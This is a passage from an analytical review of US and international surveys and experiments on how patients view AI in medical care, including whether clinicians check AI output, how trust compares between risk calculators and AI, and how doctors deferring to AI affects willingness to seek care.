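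Wanting a human check does little for patients who don't know that AI is involved. In a second report from the June survey, Pew Research Center found that 46% of adults were unsure whether their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought they had not, and 16% said they had. Many of the 37% may be mistaken. In the West Health-Gallup survey of clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, and 53% of primary care doctors had used it to review patients' test results or imaging. Only 20% of the clinicians had received any formal training in AI, so it is unclear how well they could review its output.

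In Pew's survey, 72% of respondents called it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about any AI used in their care. For a diagnosis or the analysis of a scan, 81% wanted to know, compared with 64% for a refill and 56% for scheduling. The survey also found that 63% want more say over whether providers use AI in their healthcare, while 21% are comfortable with the say they have. Current care is poor evidence of what patients accept, because someone who has never objected to an AI-assisted scan reading may not have known about it.

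### Decisions made without a clinician

People's use of their own chatbots is harder to reconcile with this caution. In January 2026 the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,007 adults for the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), an academic hospital. The hospital reported that 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.

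This figure almost certainly describes AI users only, rather than showing that half of the country already does without the human check. SSRS limits it to AI users in the headline of its own page, and other surveys suggest that fewer than half of adults use AI for health at all. Gallup and West Health found in late 2025 that 25% of adults had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, and Digital Health Insights (2026) cites a later figure of 32% from KFF, a health-policy research organisation. These surveys may have missed people who used AI for health only long ago, but probably not enough of them to bring the total above half.

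If the 51% refers to people who use AI for health, and they make up 25% to 32% of adults, then about 13% to 16% of all adults have made such a decision. If the 51% refers to people who use AI for any purpose, the share could be higher.

The choice of base also changes how much of a contradiction there is. If 51% of all adults had decided without a clinician and only 42% were open to AI in their care, at least 9% of adults would have acted against their stated view. If the first figure is instead 13% to 16% of all adults, all of them could be among the 42% who are open to AI. The poll's published totals are therefore not enough to determine whether anyone is behaving inconsistently.

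Someone in both groups might still be consistent. The question about openness concerned AI as part of a person's care, which suggests a tool that a hospital chooses. A patient chooses the chatbot on her phone, and she can rephrase the question, ask again or ignore the answer. If people object partly to having no control, as the 63% who want more say would suggest, they could reasonably refuse the hospital's AI and use their own. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what "important" meant, which could include both stopping an anticoagulant and deciding that a rash can wait.

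The fall in openness is real but may not be part of a wider trend. The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a ten-point drop is more than chance would normally produce if the earlier poll was about as large. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%. But Pew found that the public's overall view of AI's effect on health outcomes had barely changed since 2022, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions. These polls covered three different things, and people may well be becoming more used to supervised AI but more sceptical of AI in general.

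Skipped doctor's visits are a more concrete measure of behaviour. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks whether, in the past 30 days, the respondent did not see a provider "you otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. This wording is useful because it excludes people who would have stayed at home anyway. Gallup puts the number of adults who report skipping a visit after using AI at about 14 million, or roughly 5% of the adult population. Those people gave up the human check. The estimate relies on their own account of what they would have done, and it doesn't show whether the visits were necessary or whether the patients could have recognised bad advice.

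Few of these users seem to act out of great confidence in AI. According to Gallup, only 4% of people who use it for health information strongly trust its accuracy. In an earlier Pew survey described by Digital Health Insights, 48% of users found AI chatbots convenient for health information, but just 18% found them highly accurate.

### The price of a check

Survey respondents can say they want a doctor to review AI's advice without having to pay for the review. In the United States, a patient may have to pay for an appointment, wait several weeks for it and take a morning off work. These burdens correspond to the cost c in the model of when a check is worthwhile, except that the patient bears much of it herself. For some people, the practical choice is between AI's advice and no advice.

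EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist* lists the reasons recent users gave for turning to AI in the West Health-Gallup survey of late 2025. Of these users, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% could not pay for one, 21% had no time to see a doctor, and 16% could not get an appointment. A Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 adults, reported by TechTarget, also found that 38% faced long waits for care and 24% had difficulty booking it.

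But cost and access explain only part of the behaviour. The 27% who did not want to pay outnumbered the 14% who could not, and some of the 27% presumably decided that their question wasn't worth a fee. The most common use, at 71%, was to get quick answers. Most people also used chatbots in addition to seeing a doctor, with 59% looking for guidance before an appointment and 56% after one. An appointment that follows a chatbot's advice can work as an informal human check, but only if the patient mentions the advice to the doctor.

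West Health (2026) also reports that most recent users still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations. This seems to conflict with what Longoni and colleagues expected, that many people may prefer an algorithm for stigmatized conditions, although respondents may have taken "sensitive" to mean frightening rather than embarrassing.

According to West Health, 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In Pew's survey, lower-income adults were about half as likely as upper-income adults to be comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnosis and treatment. The two surveys used different income brackets and covered different uses of AI, so their results can't be matched person by person, but they suggest that lower-income people have the most doubts about medical AI and are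 also the most likely to use it without a clinician to check the answer, because they can't afford one.

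## Experiments that compare rule-based tools with AI

The 2026 polls did not cover risk calculators, but Rossi and colleagues compared them directly with AI in a survey of 1,185 US adults in June and July 2024. That was two years before Pew's survey, and attitudes may have shifted since then.

### A doctor alone, with a calculator or with AI

Participants imagined six medical decisions. In four, a doctor recommended a biopsy after a suspicious chest X-ray, a colonoscopy because of a high risk of colon cancer, a psychiatric evaluation for possible depression, or a vaccine against RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. The fifth concerned treatment for a relative in intensive care with warning signs of sepsis. In the last, a patient with heart failure in the emergency room was advised to go home because the predicted risk was low.

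Each participant saw two decisions with a doctor alone, two with a doctor who used a risk calculator and two with a doctor who used AI. The researchers randomly assigned decisions to these arrangements. After each decision, participants said how likely they were to follow the doctor's recommendation and whether they agreed with a statement such as "I trust the doctor and AI to make a recommendation". After all six decisions, they chose the arrangement they would prefer for each condition.

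| | Doctor alone | Doctor with calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** (odds ratio) | 1.35 | 1 (baseline) | 0.59 |
| **Intention to act** (odds ratio) | 0.88 | 1 (baseline) | 0.84 |
| **First choice for depression** | 42.1% | 40.0% | 17.9% |

The odds ratios compare people who answered positively with people who answered negatively, leaving out those who were neutral or undecided. The reference group was white men of the baby-boom generation with average scores on the other traits, considering the sepsis decision. Among those in this group who took a side, the fitted odds imply that about 90% would trust a doctor alone, 86% a doctor with a calculator, and 79% a doctor with AI. Most would therefore trust all three, but using AI reduces trust in the doctor more than using a calculator does.

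The difference in intention was much smaller. In the same group, about 89% of those who took a side would act on the advice of a doctor with a calculator, compared with 87% for a doctor with AI. The odds ratio was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.99 that only just excludes no difference. When planning the survey, Rossi and colleagues treated a gap of 15 percentage points as large enough to matter in practice.

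The researchers say in their discussion that AI did not change how likely people were to act. This fits a comparison with the doctor alone, where there was almost no difference (0.84 / 0.88 = 0.95), but not the comparison with the calculator, where their own analysis found the small drop.

The advice affected people's intentions far more than the type of tool that gave it. The odds of intending to go home with heart failure were 0.24 times the odds of intending to have the relative treated for sepsis, and the ratio for the psychiatric evaluation was 0.29. People may hesitate to accept less care than they expected, whether a person or a tool recommends it.

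Participants chose among a doctor alone, a doctor with a calculator and a doctor with AI. The doctor with a calculator was the most popular option for five of the six conditions, with 46.2% to 53.6% of the choices. For depression, the doctor alone was narrowly the most popular. The doctor with AI was the least popular for all six conditions, with 17.9% to 21.1%.

### Why people can trust one arrangement and choose another

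Participants trusted the doctor alone most, but usually preferred a doctor with a calculator. These answers are compatible because trusting something and preferring it are different. A woman with atrial fibrillation, for example, might trust her doctor almost completely and a calculated stroke risk score a little less. She may trust the two together less than the doctor alone, because the score could also be wrong. But she may still prefer that the doctor use the score, since it adds information and the doctor can disregard a result that looks odd.

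The preference question also recorded only people's first choice, so someone who liked both tools but slightly preferred the calculator counted only for the calculator. The four in five people who didn't choose AI would therefore not necessarily refuse to see a doctor who used it. Even for depression, where the doctor alone was the most common choice, 57.9% chose one of the two tools.

Even before the current concern about AI, people trusted doctors less if they used software. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine seeing a doctor about a possible ankle fracture or deep-vein blood clot. They repeated the ankle experiment with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. Participants always gave the highest rating for diagnostic ability to the doctor who used no aid, even when the alternative was a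 doctor whose aid came from a prestigious medical centre.

People who think less of doctors for using diagnostic software seem to object to the computer rather than to the doctor seeking help. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (2013), Shaffer, Probst and colleagues compared ratings of an unaided doctor, a doctor who used a computerised aid and a doctor who asked an expert colleague. Participants rated the unaided doctor above the one who used the aid, but not above the one who asked the colleague. The objection to the computer was stronger among participants who believed that their health depended mainly on their own actions.

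In *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023) asked 730 UK adults to imagine a doctor whose computerised aid recommended a test to rule out serious disease. Participants were more satisfied, and more likely to recommend the doctor, when the doctor followed the aid's advice. The doctor used the aid in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether people like doctors to use one. The results do suggest that patients may be unhappy if a doctor decides against a test that a computer has recommended for something serious. That would be a problem for human checks, because clinicians must be able to reject the output.

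### What the definitions may have done

Participants read Rossi and colleagues' definitions of the two tools just before the scenarios. The calculator definition came with a picture, while the AI definition ended with a warning that AI can't always explain itself. This gave participants a reason to prefer the calculator before they began to answer. Rossi and colleagues accept that their definitions probably influenced the results. They wrote their own because they found no standard definitions for the public on sites such as MedlinePlus.

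The definitions are roughly true, which weakens this objection. A simple formula is usually easier to explain than a large learned model, and people who know this may reasonably prefer the formula. But the survey can't show that people made the distinction before the researchers pointed it out. The definitions also covered only one difference between the tools. Mentioning how much more patient data a learned model can use might have shifted some answers toward the learned model.

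The name "AI" could also have lowered trust, independently of the definition. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI! (2021)* examined software that managers use to evaluate employees or assign work to them, and varied only what the software was called. For evaluating work, participants trusted an "algorithm" 0.56 points more than "artificial intelligence". For assigning work, that difference disappeared. Participants trusted "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" and an "automated system" all significantly less than a human manager, but trusted a "computer program" about as much as the manager. Because the effect of a name depends on the task, these figures can't show how much the name "AI" affected trust in the medical scenarios.

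Medical advice shows a similar effect. According to MDLinx's *Study shows people place little trust in medical advice*, which summarises *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, researchers gave more than 2,000 people identical advice, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor helped by AI. People trusted it less when the label mentioned AI, with or without a doctor. The text was the same, so neither its quality nor its fluency can explain the difference.

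A third possibility is that the explanation of how AI works put people off, but *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) gives some evidence against this. It tested different ways of telling people about the risks of using language models for health information, and an explanation of how the models work had no significant effect on trust. For medical questions, though, people's comfort with a language model relative to an ordinary web search was lower with any of the four messages than with none. If the finding on trust also applies to Rossi and colleagues' definition, its account of how AI learns from data probably had little effect, and the warning at the end is the likelier cause. This is a guess, because the two experiments covered different kinds of AI and used different comparisons.

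### AI that highlights and AI that diagnoses

Rossi and colleagues had a doctor make the recommendation in every version, so their results are about which tool people want a doctor to use. They can't show whether anyone would accept a calculator's advice with no doctor involved. Rossi and colleagues also didn't specify how the doctor used the tool. The doctor could have made a diagnosis before looking at the prediction, or read the prediction first and agreed with it.

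Schaffernak and colleagues varied the AI's role in two experiments with imagined eye consultations, which ranged from a screening for diabetic eye disease to an emergency with a detached retina. In the first experiment, each of the 489 participants read about a doctor who worked either without AI, with descriptive support or with diagnostic support. In descriptive support, the AI highlighted features in the images and left the doctor to interpret them. In diagnostic support, it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis.

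Trust in the doctor's decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. The first two did not differ significantly, and trust fell only when the AI offered its own diagnosis. Participants also rated the doctor as less trustworthy with diagnostic support (4.93) than with descriptive support (5.40).

Some participants proposed that the doctor should reach a diagnosis before seeing what the AI suggested. Schaffernak and colleagues tested this in the second experiment, with 570 people. In half of the AI versions, the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. In the other half, the doctor assessed the images and told the patient the result before turning to the AI. Average trust was as follows:

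| | Doctor sees images and AI output together | Doctor judges first, then sees AI output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI highlights features** | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| **AI suggests a diagnosis** | 4.87 | 5.35 |

When the doctor saw everything together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting. When the doctor judged first, the gap was 0.19, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A doctor who used no AI scored 5.17 for trust, and both kinds of AI highlighting raised trust above that level by more than chance would explain.

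People's willingness to follow the advice changed less. In the first experiment, it did not differ significantly between diagnostic support (average 5.42) and descriptive support (5.62). In the second, when the doctor saw everything together, it was significantly lower with a suggested diagnosis (5.38) than with highlighting (5.89). The gap was again smaller when the doctor judged first, but this narrowing could be due to chance (p = .07).

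Schaffernak and colleagues suggest that willingness stayed high because every consultation ended with a worrying finding that needed action. A patient who doubts how the doctor reached a diagnosis may still accept treatment to be safe. Rossi and colleagues' finding that participants were reluctant to go home with heart failure fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the type of AI support might matter more when the advice is to do nothing, but neither team tested that case separately.

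The samples also limit what we can conclude. Participants were about 25 years old on average, around 70% were women, and most were employees studying part-time, but two of the four consultations concerned diseases that mainly affect older people. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered what the doctor had done with the AI, 95 in the first experiment and 189 in the second. When the researchers included them, the results for trust were much the same, but the difference in concern about uniqueness was no longer statistically significant in the first experiment, so that finding is weaker.

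Having the doctor judge first also changed two things at once, because patients knew the doctor had formed an opinion and also heard what it was. One participant found the AI reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand". A doctor who silently wrote down a diagnosis before opening the software might be just as independent but earn less trust. Judging first would also take extra time, and hospitals hope AI will save time. Patients might like this order even if it doesn't make doctors more accurate.

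### Which reasons fit the results

Two of the six reasons for wanting a check, responsibility and the wish to be heard, can't easily explain why people trusted the calculator more than AI. In both versions, a doctor was there to answer for the decision and to listen.

Uniqueness neglect, the worry about being treated as an average case, can't explain the preference for calculators either, since a calculator that uses only a few facts should have seemed less personal than AI. When Rossi and colleagues asked participants to describe any concerns about each source, a lack of personalisation was the main concern of 37 people (3.1%) writing about calculators and 25 (2.1%) writing about AI. One complained of calculators that "its all numbers and everyone is different".

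Only 21 people (1.8%) wrote mainly about transparency when asked about AI, although the researchers had told all participants that AI can't always explain itself. For calculators, the figure was 9 (0.8%). Inspecting the reasoning may therefore not have been what participants mainly wanted. Fear of mistakes was about as common for both tools, with 8.5% raising accuracy for AI and 9.1% for calculators. The clearest difference was in general statements of trust or distrust, such as "I'll never have faith in a machine!" These made up 8.8% of the answers about AI and 1.7% of those about calculators.

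These counts are rough because the researchers gave each answer a single code, so a comment about both errors and secrecy counted under only one heading. People who wrote that they just don't trust AI may also have had a reason they didn't give. Still, the comments contain little evidence that people preferred calculators because they had thought about it and wanted to check the steps.

Other research is mixed on how much people value explanations. The review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a survey in which dermatology patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). Of those patients, 41.6% said they would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. The review also describes a UK study in which members of citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one.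 For healthcare, between 86% and 92% chose the more accurate system. Perhaps people want an explanation partly as evidence that the system is right, and want it less when they already know which system is more accurate. Rossi and colleagues gave their participants no accuracy figures, so the participants may have taken the calculator's openness as a sign of quality.

The validation argument has some support from *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, an experiment that varied what people learned about an AI device. Learning that a healthcare professional would oversee the device reduced the odds that they would seek a second opinion (odds ratio 0.75) and raised the odds that they intended to use the device (1.47). Learning that a regulator had approved it had similar effects, with odds ratios of 0.63 and 1.73. The confidence intervals overlap, so approval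 wasn't clearly more effective than oversight. But some people are evidently reassured that someone has checked the system as a whole, which is roughly what publication and testing do for a stroke score.

Schaffernak and colleagues' second experiment gives the strongest evidence that people want a human check because they fear a doctor will go along with an AI's mistake. Trust was 0.48 points higher when the doctor judged before seeing the AI's suggested diagnosis. The order did not change how opaque or well validated the suggestion was, or which doctor was responsible for the decision, so people must have been responding to something about the doctor's part in the process. Their comments suggest that it was this fear.

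This concern is mainly about whether the reviewer would catch mistakes. The earlier model of when a check is worthwhile represents this as d, the share of errors the reviewer catches. A doctor who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's suggestion, and participants seem to have expected such a doctor to catch more errors. They also seem to have wanted more from a human check than a clinician's agreement. On this evidence, patients would be more reassured to hear that a doctor examines the images first than that "a doctor reviews every result."

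### The missing experiment

These experiments don't show whether people want a doctor's review more for an AI-generated recommendation than for one from a rule-based tool. The AI in Rossi and colleagues' study predicted a risk but didn't write advice. Their questionnaire included some items on generative AI, but they didn't report those results in the paper.

A direct test would give everyone the same advice and vary two things: where it came from, and whether a clinician had reviewed it. For example, participants could imagine having atrial fibrillation and receiving a one-paragraph recommendation to start an anticoagulant. Half would learn that it came from a published points score and half that a language model wrote it. Within each half, some would learn that a doctor had read their notes and approved the advice, and the others that nobody had. These invented results show the average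 willingness to start the drug, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No clinician reviewed it | A clinician approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Published score** | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| **Language model** | 3.6 | 5.2 |

The number that matters is the extra effect of review on the generated advice:

(5.2 − 3.6) − (5.4 − 5.0) = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2

If a review helped both sources about equally, people might still like the language model less, but their wish for a doctor's involvement would have little to do with whether the advice came from rules or AI. Only a clearly larger benefit for the language model would show that generated advice creates an additional demand for a check. Rossi and colleagues' two tools both fit best in the right-hand column, so their results can't measure this difference in benefit, however large the gap between the tools.

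Researchers already know how to keep the advice the same while changing its apparent source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians advice on chest X-rays that was written entirely by human experts, but presented some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it seemed to come from AI.

The experiment would also have to state how accurate each source is, or participants would guess. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of tools that help people decide whether and where to seek care. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for symptom apps and from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models, so a participant told only that advice came from "an app" or "a chatbot" could reasonably assume almost any level of accuracy. The descriptions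 would also have to omit which source offers explanations, or vary that separately.

Several recent studies come close to comparing rule-based tools with AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) compared advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT in an experiment with 1,502 US adults. Participants found the human more credible, though they generally saw the AI's advice as competent. The experiment covered generated advice well but did not compare it with a published rule. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery* surveyed patients at a single centre and found low confidence in recommendations from a language model alone. Describing a physician as using one for support did not meaningfully reduce confidence in the physician. A doctor's involvement therefore made a large difference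 to how patients saw generated advice, but the study did not test whether it would matter as much for a points score.

Ratings alone might mislead even in a well-designed version. In the invented example, ratings of the published score start at 5.0, so they have less room to rise than ratings of the language model, which could create part of the extra effect. Researchers could avoid this problem by having participants choose between starting the tablets today and waiting a week for a doctor to look at the advice, then counting how many waited for each source.

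Such a choice would still be hypothetical. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, notes that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice about symptoms comes largely from what they say they intend to do. A clinic could study behaviour closer to real life by using low-risk advice, such as when to book a routine blood test. It could send some patients a reminder based on the guideline and others one written by a language model, tell each patient truthfully which kind they received, and record how many phoned to ask for a clinician before booking.

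## Experiments that add or remove the clinician

Rossi and colleagues kept a doctor in every scenario. Other researchers have described the same AI with and without a clinician, or the same clinician with and without AI. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies use different baselines.

### The value of a clinician's presence

Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to imagine a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby medical facility, a booth would photograph the rash and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. Participants saw six pairs of visits to this facility and chose the visit they preferred from each pair. Every visit used AI and cost the same, but the visits differed in six features: whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data it was trained on, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a prestigious American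 medical centre) and the local hospital had each approved it.

In this conjoint experiment, the researchers set all the features at random, so they could compare how often people chose visits with and without a clinician while the other features averaged out. They could then infer how much a clinician mattered to participants from their choices, without having to ask them.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
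|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
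| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | 7.8 |

Participants were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if it had a clinician. They had to pick one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. This means they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time. The paper describes this as "18.4% more likely," but the relative increase is about 45%.

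Proven performance may not easily replace the clinician. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist was worth 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than adding a clinician. The 32.5 points measure the improvement over AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which a hospital would have little reason to offer.

Adding up the effects gives a rough comparison of two visits:

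Clinician present, AI as good as a general practitioner: 18.4 + 19.1 = 37.5

No clinician, AI better than a specialist: 32.5

The visit with the clinician scores slightly higher. If the AI in the second visit also had FDA approval and the AI in the first did not, the second visit would score higher, at 43.6. On this evidence, many people would give up the clinician for an excellent AI system that was also independently approved, but excellence alone might not be enough. These sums assume that each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others, and Bracic and colleagues did not estimate the effects of particular combinations.

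Those combinations, unlike the published averages, could show whether people want the clinician mainly to catch errors. If they do, the clinician should matter less to them as the AI improves.

AI as good as a general practitioner and the presence of a clinician had almost the same effect on which visit people chose, but the AI's performance raised ratings of trust in the diagnosis more. This is slight evidence that people wanted a clinician partly for reasons other than a more reliable diagnosis.

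A rash is also a fairly low-stakes problem. Participants had to take the AI's performance as given, whereas a real patient would have to hear about a system's record and believe it. Bracic and colleagues point out that a strong preference for clinicians limits how far AI can extend care to places with too few of them.

For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and to choose between a specialist and a clinic where a machine did all the medical analysis. Weighted to match the population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic. Hearing from their own doctor that the AI was proven more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it (odds ratio 1.48), which would increase a 45% share to about 55%.

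In some versions, the patient's own doctor promised to explain the results from whichever clinic the patient chose and to use them in forming a final opinion. In others, the diagnosis arrived through an online portal. The doctor's promise had no significant effect on which clinic people chose. If people mainly object to acting on a machine's diagnosis before a doctor has considered it, the promise should have shifted choices from the specialist toward the AI clinic.

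Offering a trained counsellor at the AI clinic who would listen to the patient for 45 minutes did help (odds ratio 1.27). A promise to tailor the AI's advice to 36 of the patient's own measurements and attributes made no significant difference. These results support the argument about being heard and count somewhat against uniqueness neglect.

### Whether oversight raises trust

Bracic and colleagues varied only the clinician's presence, but *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* comes closer to testing a human check. Its 340 participants, volunteers from a US research registry, imagined that a provider had recommended a smartwatch app to look for atrial fibrillation. The researchers varied eight items on the app's information label, including whether the patient's own provider had verified the results. As the previous section noted, being told that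 the provider had verified them made people more willing to use the device and less likely to want a second opinion.

The effect of oversight information on trust depended on how the researchers asked. When participants saw two labels side by side, it made them 15.5 percentage points more likely to pick the device with that information as the one they would trust more, and 17.9 points more likely to pick it as the one they would use. When they rated one label at a time, the odds ratio for trusting the device's results was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.55). The interval includes 1, so the effect could be due to chance, as could the small reduction in doubts. The paper's summary attributes higher trust and fewer doubts to oversight, which is a stronger claim than the single-label ratings support.

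The analysis of trust may have understated the effect of oversight because it adjusted for how credible participants found the label, and oversight itself made the label more credible (odds ratio 1.60). If oversight raises trust in the device by making the label more believable, the adjustment would remove some of that gain. However, intention still rose after the same adjustment.

Intention may have risen more clearly than trust because participants rated their trust in the device's results, and a doctor's review doesn't make the watch better at detecting an irregular rhythm. A woman could doubt the watch as much as before and still be willing to wear it because her doctor will look at the alerts.

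Oversight mattered most to older people and to people who knew little about AI. In the side-by-side test, it made people aged 55 or over 30.1 percentage points more likely to choose to use the device, compared with about 13 points for younger adults. The effect was 25.3 points for people who were at most somewhat familiar with AI and 9.6 points for those who knew it well. If people wanted a check because they had seen AI make mistakes, those who knew AI well should probably have valued oversight more, though they may also have seen AI get many things right.

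The participants were well educated (78% had at least a bachelor's degree). A label without the item left out whether anyone would check, but still included advice to talk to a doctor after an alert. Some participants may have assumed that a doctor was checking anyway, in which case the experiment would understate the value of oversight.

### The same advice under three labels

A doctor's review had a much smaller effect in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, in which people read identical advice under different labels. The two experiments included 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities and 1,230 people in the UK. The advice covered giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group saw it labelled as coming from a doctor, another from an AI chatbot, and the third from a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised.

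In the first experiment, people rated the doctor's advice as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations. This is a small gap: a randomly chosen person who thought a doctor had written the advice would rate it higher than one who thought a chatbot had about 58% of the time. The doctor's advice also rated 0.29 standard deviations higher than chatbot advice revised by a doctor. The results for empathy were almost the same, and the second experiment repeated the pattern. Having a doctor revise the chatbot's advice therefore didn't measurably improve its ratings for reliability or empathy.

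Participants in the second experiment were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had helped to produce it. All three groups found the text equally easy to understand, so participants didn't rate the AI answers lower on every measure. At the end, people could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. About one in five did so, with no significant difference between the doctor's platform and either of the others. This was the only measure of participants' behavior, and it didn't show a dislike of AI, although saving a link is not the same as relying on the advice.

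All participants read answers that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT 3.5 and a physician had edited and checked for accuracy, so the third label was the closest to the truth. People preferred these answers when they thought no AI was involved.

The same three researchers then looked at how AI affects the doctor's own reputation. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants gave these average ratings out of 5:

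| | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| **Trustworthiness** | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| **Empathy** | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| **Willingness to book an appointment** | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Any mention of AI lowered all four ratings, and the three uses did not differ significantly from each other. Fear of a wrong diagnosis can't easily explain the drop for administrative AI, which handles paperwork. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may worry about doctors relying too much on AI, seeing less of their patients, exposing data or raising costs. The advertisements may also have exaggerated the effect, because a doctor who advertises AI can seem to be boasting, and patients could dislike that more than the software. None of the advertisements mentioned any other technology, so the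 experiment can't show how much of the drop was specific to AI.

### Two different baselines

Bracic and colleagues found that adding a clinician made AI more attractive to participants, while Reis and colleagues found that adding AI made clinicians less attractive. Both results can be true if people rate the combination above AI alone but below a clinician alone. Suppose they rate a clinician alone at 5, a clinician with AI at 4 and AI alone at 3. Adding a clinician to AI then raises the rating by 1 point, and adding AI to a clinician lowers it by the same amount.

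Neither experiment let participants choose among a clinician alone, a clinician using AI, and AI alone, because every visit in Bracic and colleagues' experiment used AI and every advertisement in Reis and colleagues' included a clinician. Together, the results suggest that patients prefer the three options in that order. The national polls fit this ranking, since people were far more comfortable with AI when a doctor was involved. A hospital that adds a clinician to an autonomous AI system can therefore expect patients to welcome the change, while one that adds AI to ordinary consultations may lose some trust even if clinicians check everything.

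However, the baseline doesn't explain the results of the three-label experiments. Those experiments included all three arrangements, and people rated the chatbot with a doctor no higher than the chatbot alone. This conflicts with the benefit Bracic and colleagues found.

The most likely reason is that the studies presented the options differently. Bracic and colleagues' participants compared visits side by side, where a missing clinician is obvious. In the three-label experiments, each person saw only one label. The smartwatch study used both methods with the same people, and oversight clearly raised trust only in the side-by-side test. Patients usually encounter one arrangement at a time, so conjoint experiments may exaggerate how much a clinician's involvement affects their trust in practice.

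The type of involvement could also matter. A clinician in the room can answer questions and examine the rash, but patients don't see a doctor who revises a chatbot's text. The chatbot's answers also read well already, so participants may have seen little for a doctor to improve. The review might have been more valuable if the answers had been dangerous or confusing.

### When the doctor defers to the AI

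A doctor can use AI to sort records, or can carry out its plan without question. Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?*, tested how much this difference matters with 2,790 people in China. Participants imagined taking a persistent headache to Dr Zhang, a family doctor with 15 years' experience. They then rated their willingness to continue treatment with him or her from 1 to 7. Those who read about a Dr Zhang who used no AI gave an average of 5.94. The others read about a doctor who used either a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT, or one made for medicine:

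| | General-purpose model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| **AI helps with the records, doctor decides** | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| **AI makes suggestions, doctor verifies them** | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| **AI makes the plan, doctor follows it completely** | 4.16 | 4.66 |

The middle row describes a human check, since the doctor tells the patient that the AI's suggestion makes sense but still needs confirming. With the general-purpose model, willingness was only 0.05 points lower under this arrangement than when the AI just organised records. It was a further 1.03 points lower when the doctor deferred to the AI without checking. With the medical model, the two drops were 0.20 and 0.72 points.

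People therefore seemed fairly relaxed about AI helping with the diagnosis, as long as the doctor verified its contribution. A doctor was present in every version, so the doctor's presence alone cannot explain the large drop at the end. This fits what Schaffernak and colleagues found about doctors who form their own opinion before consulting the AI. It also suggests that patients would object to a check if they knew the doctor approved everything.

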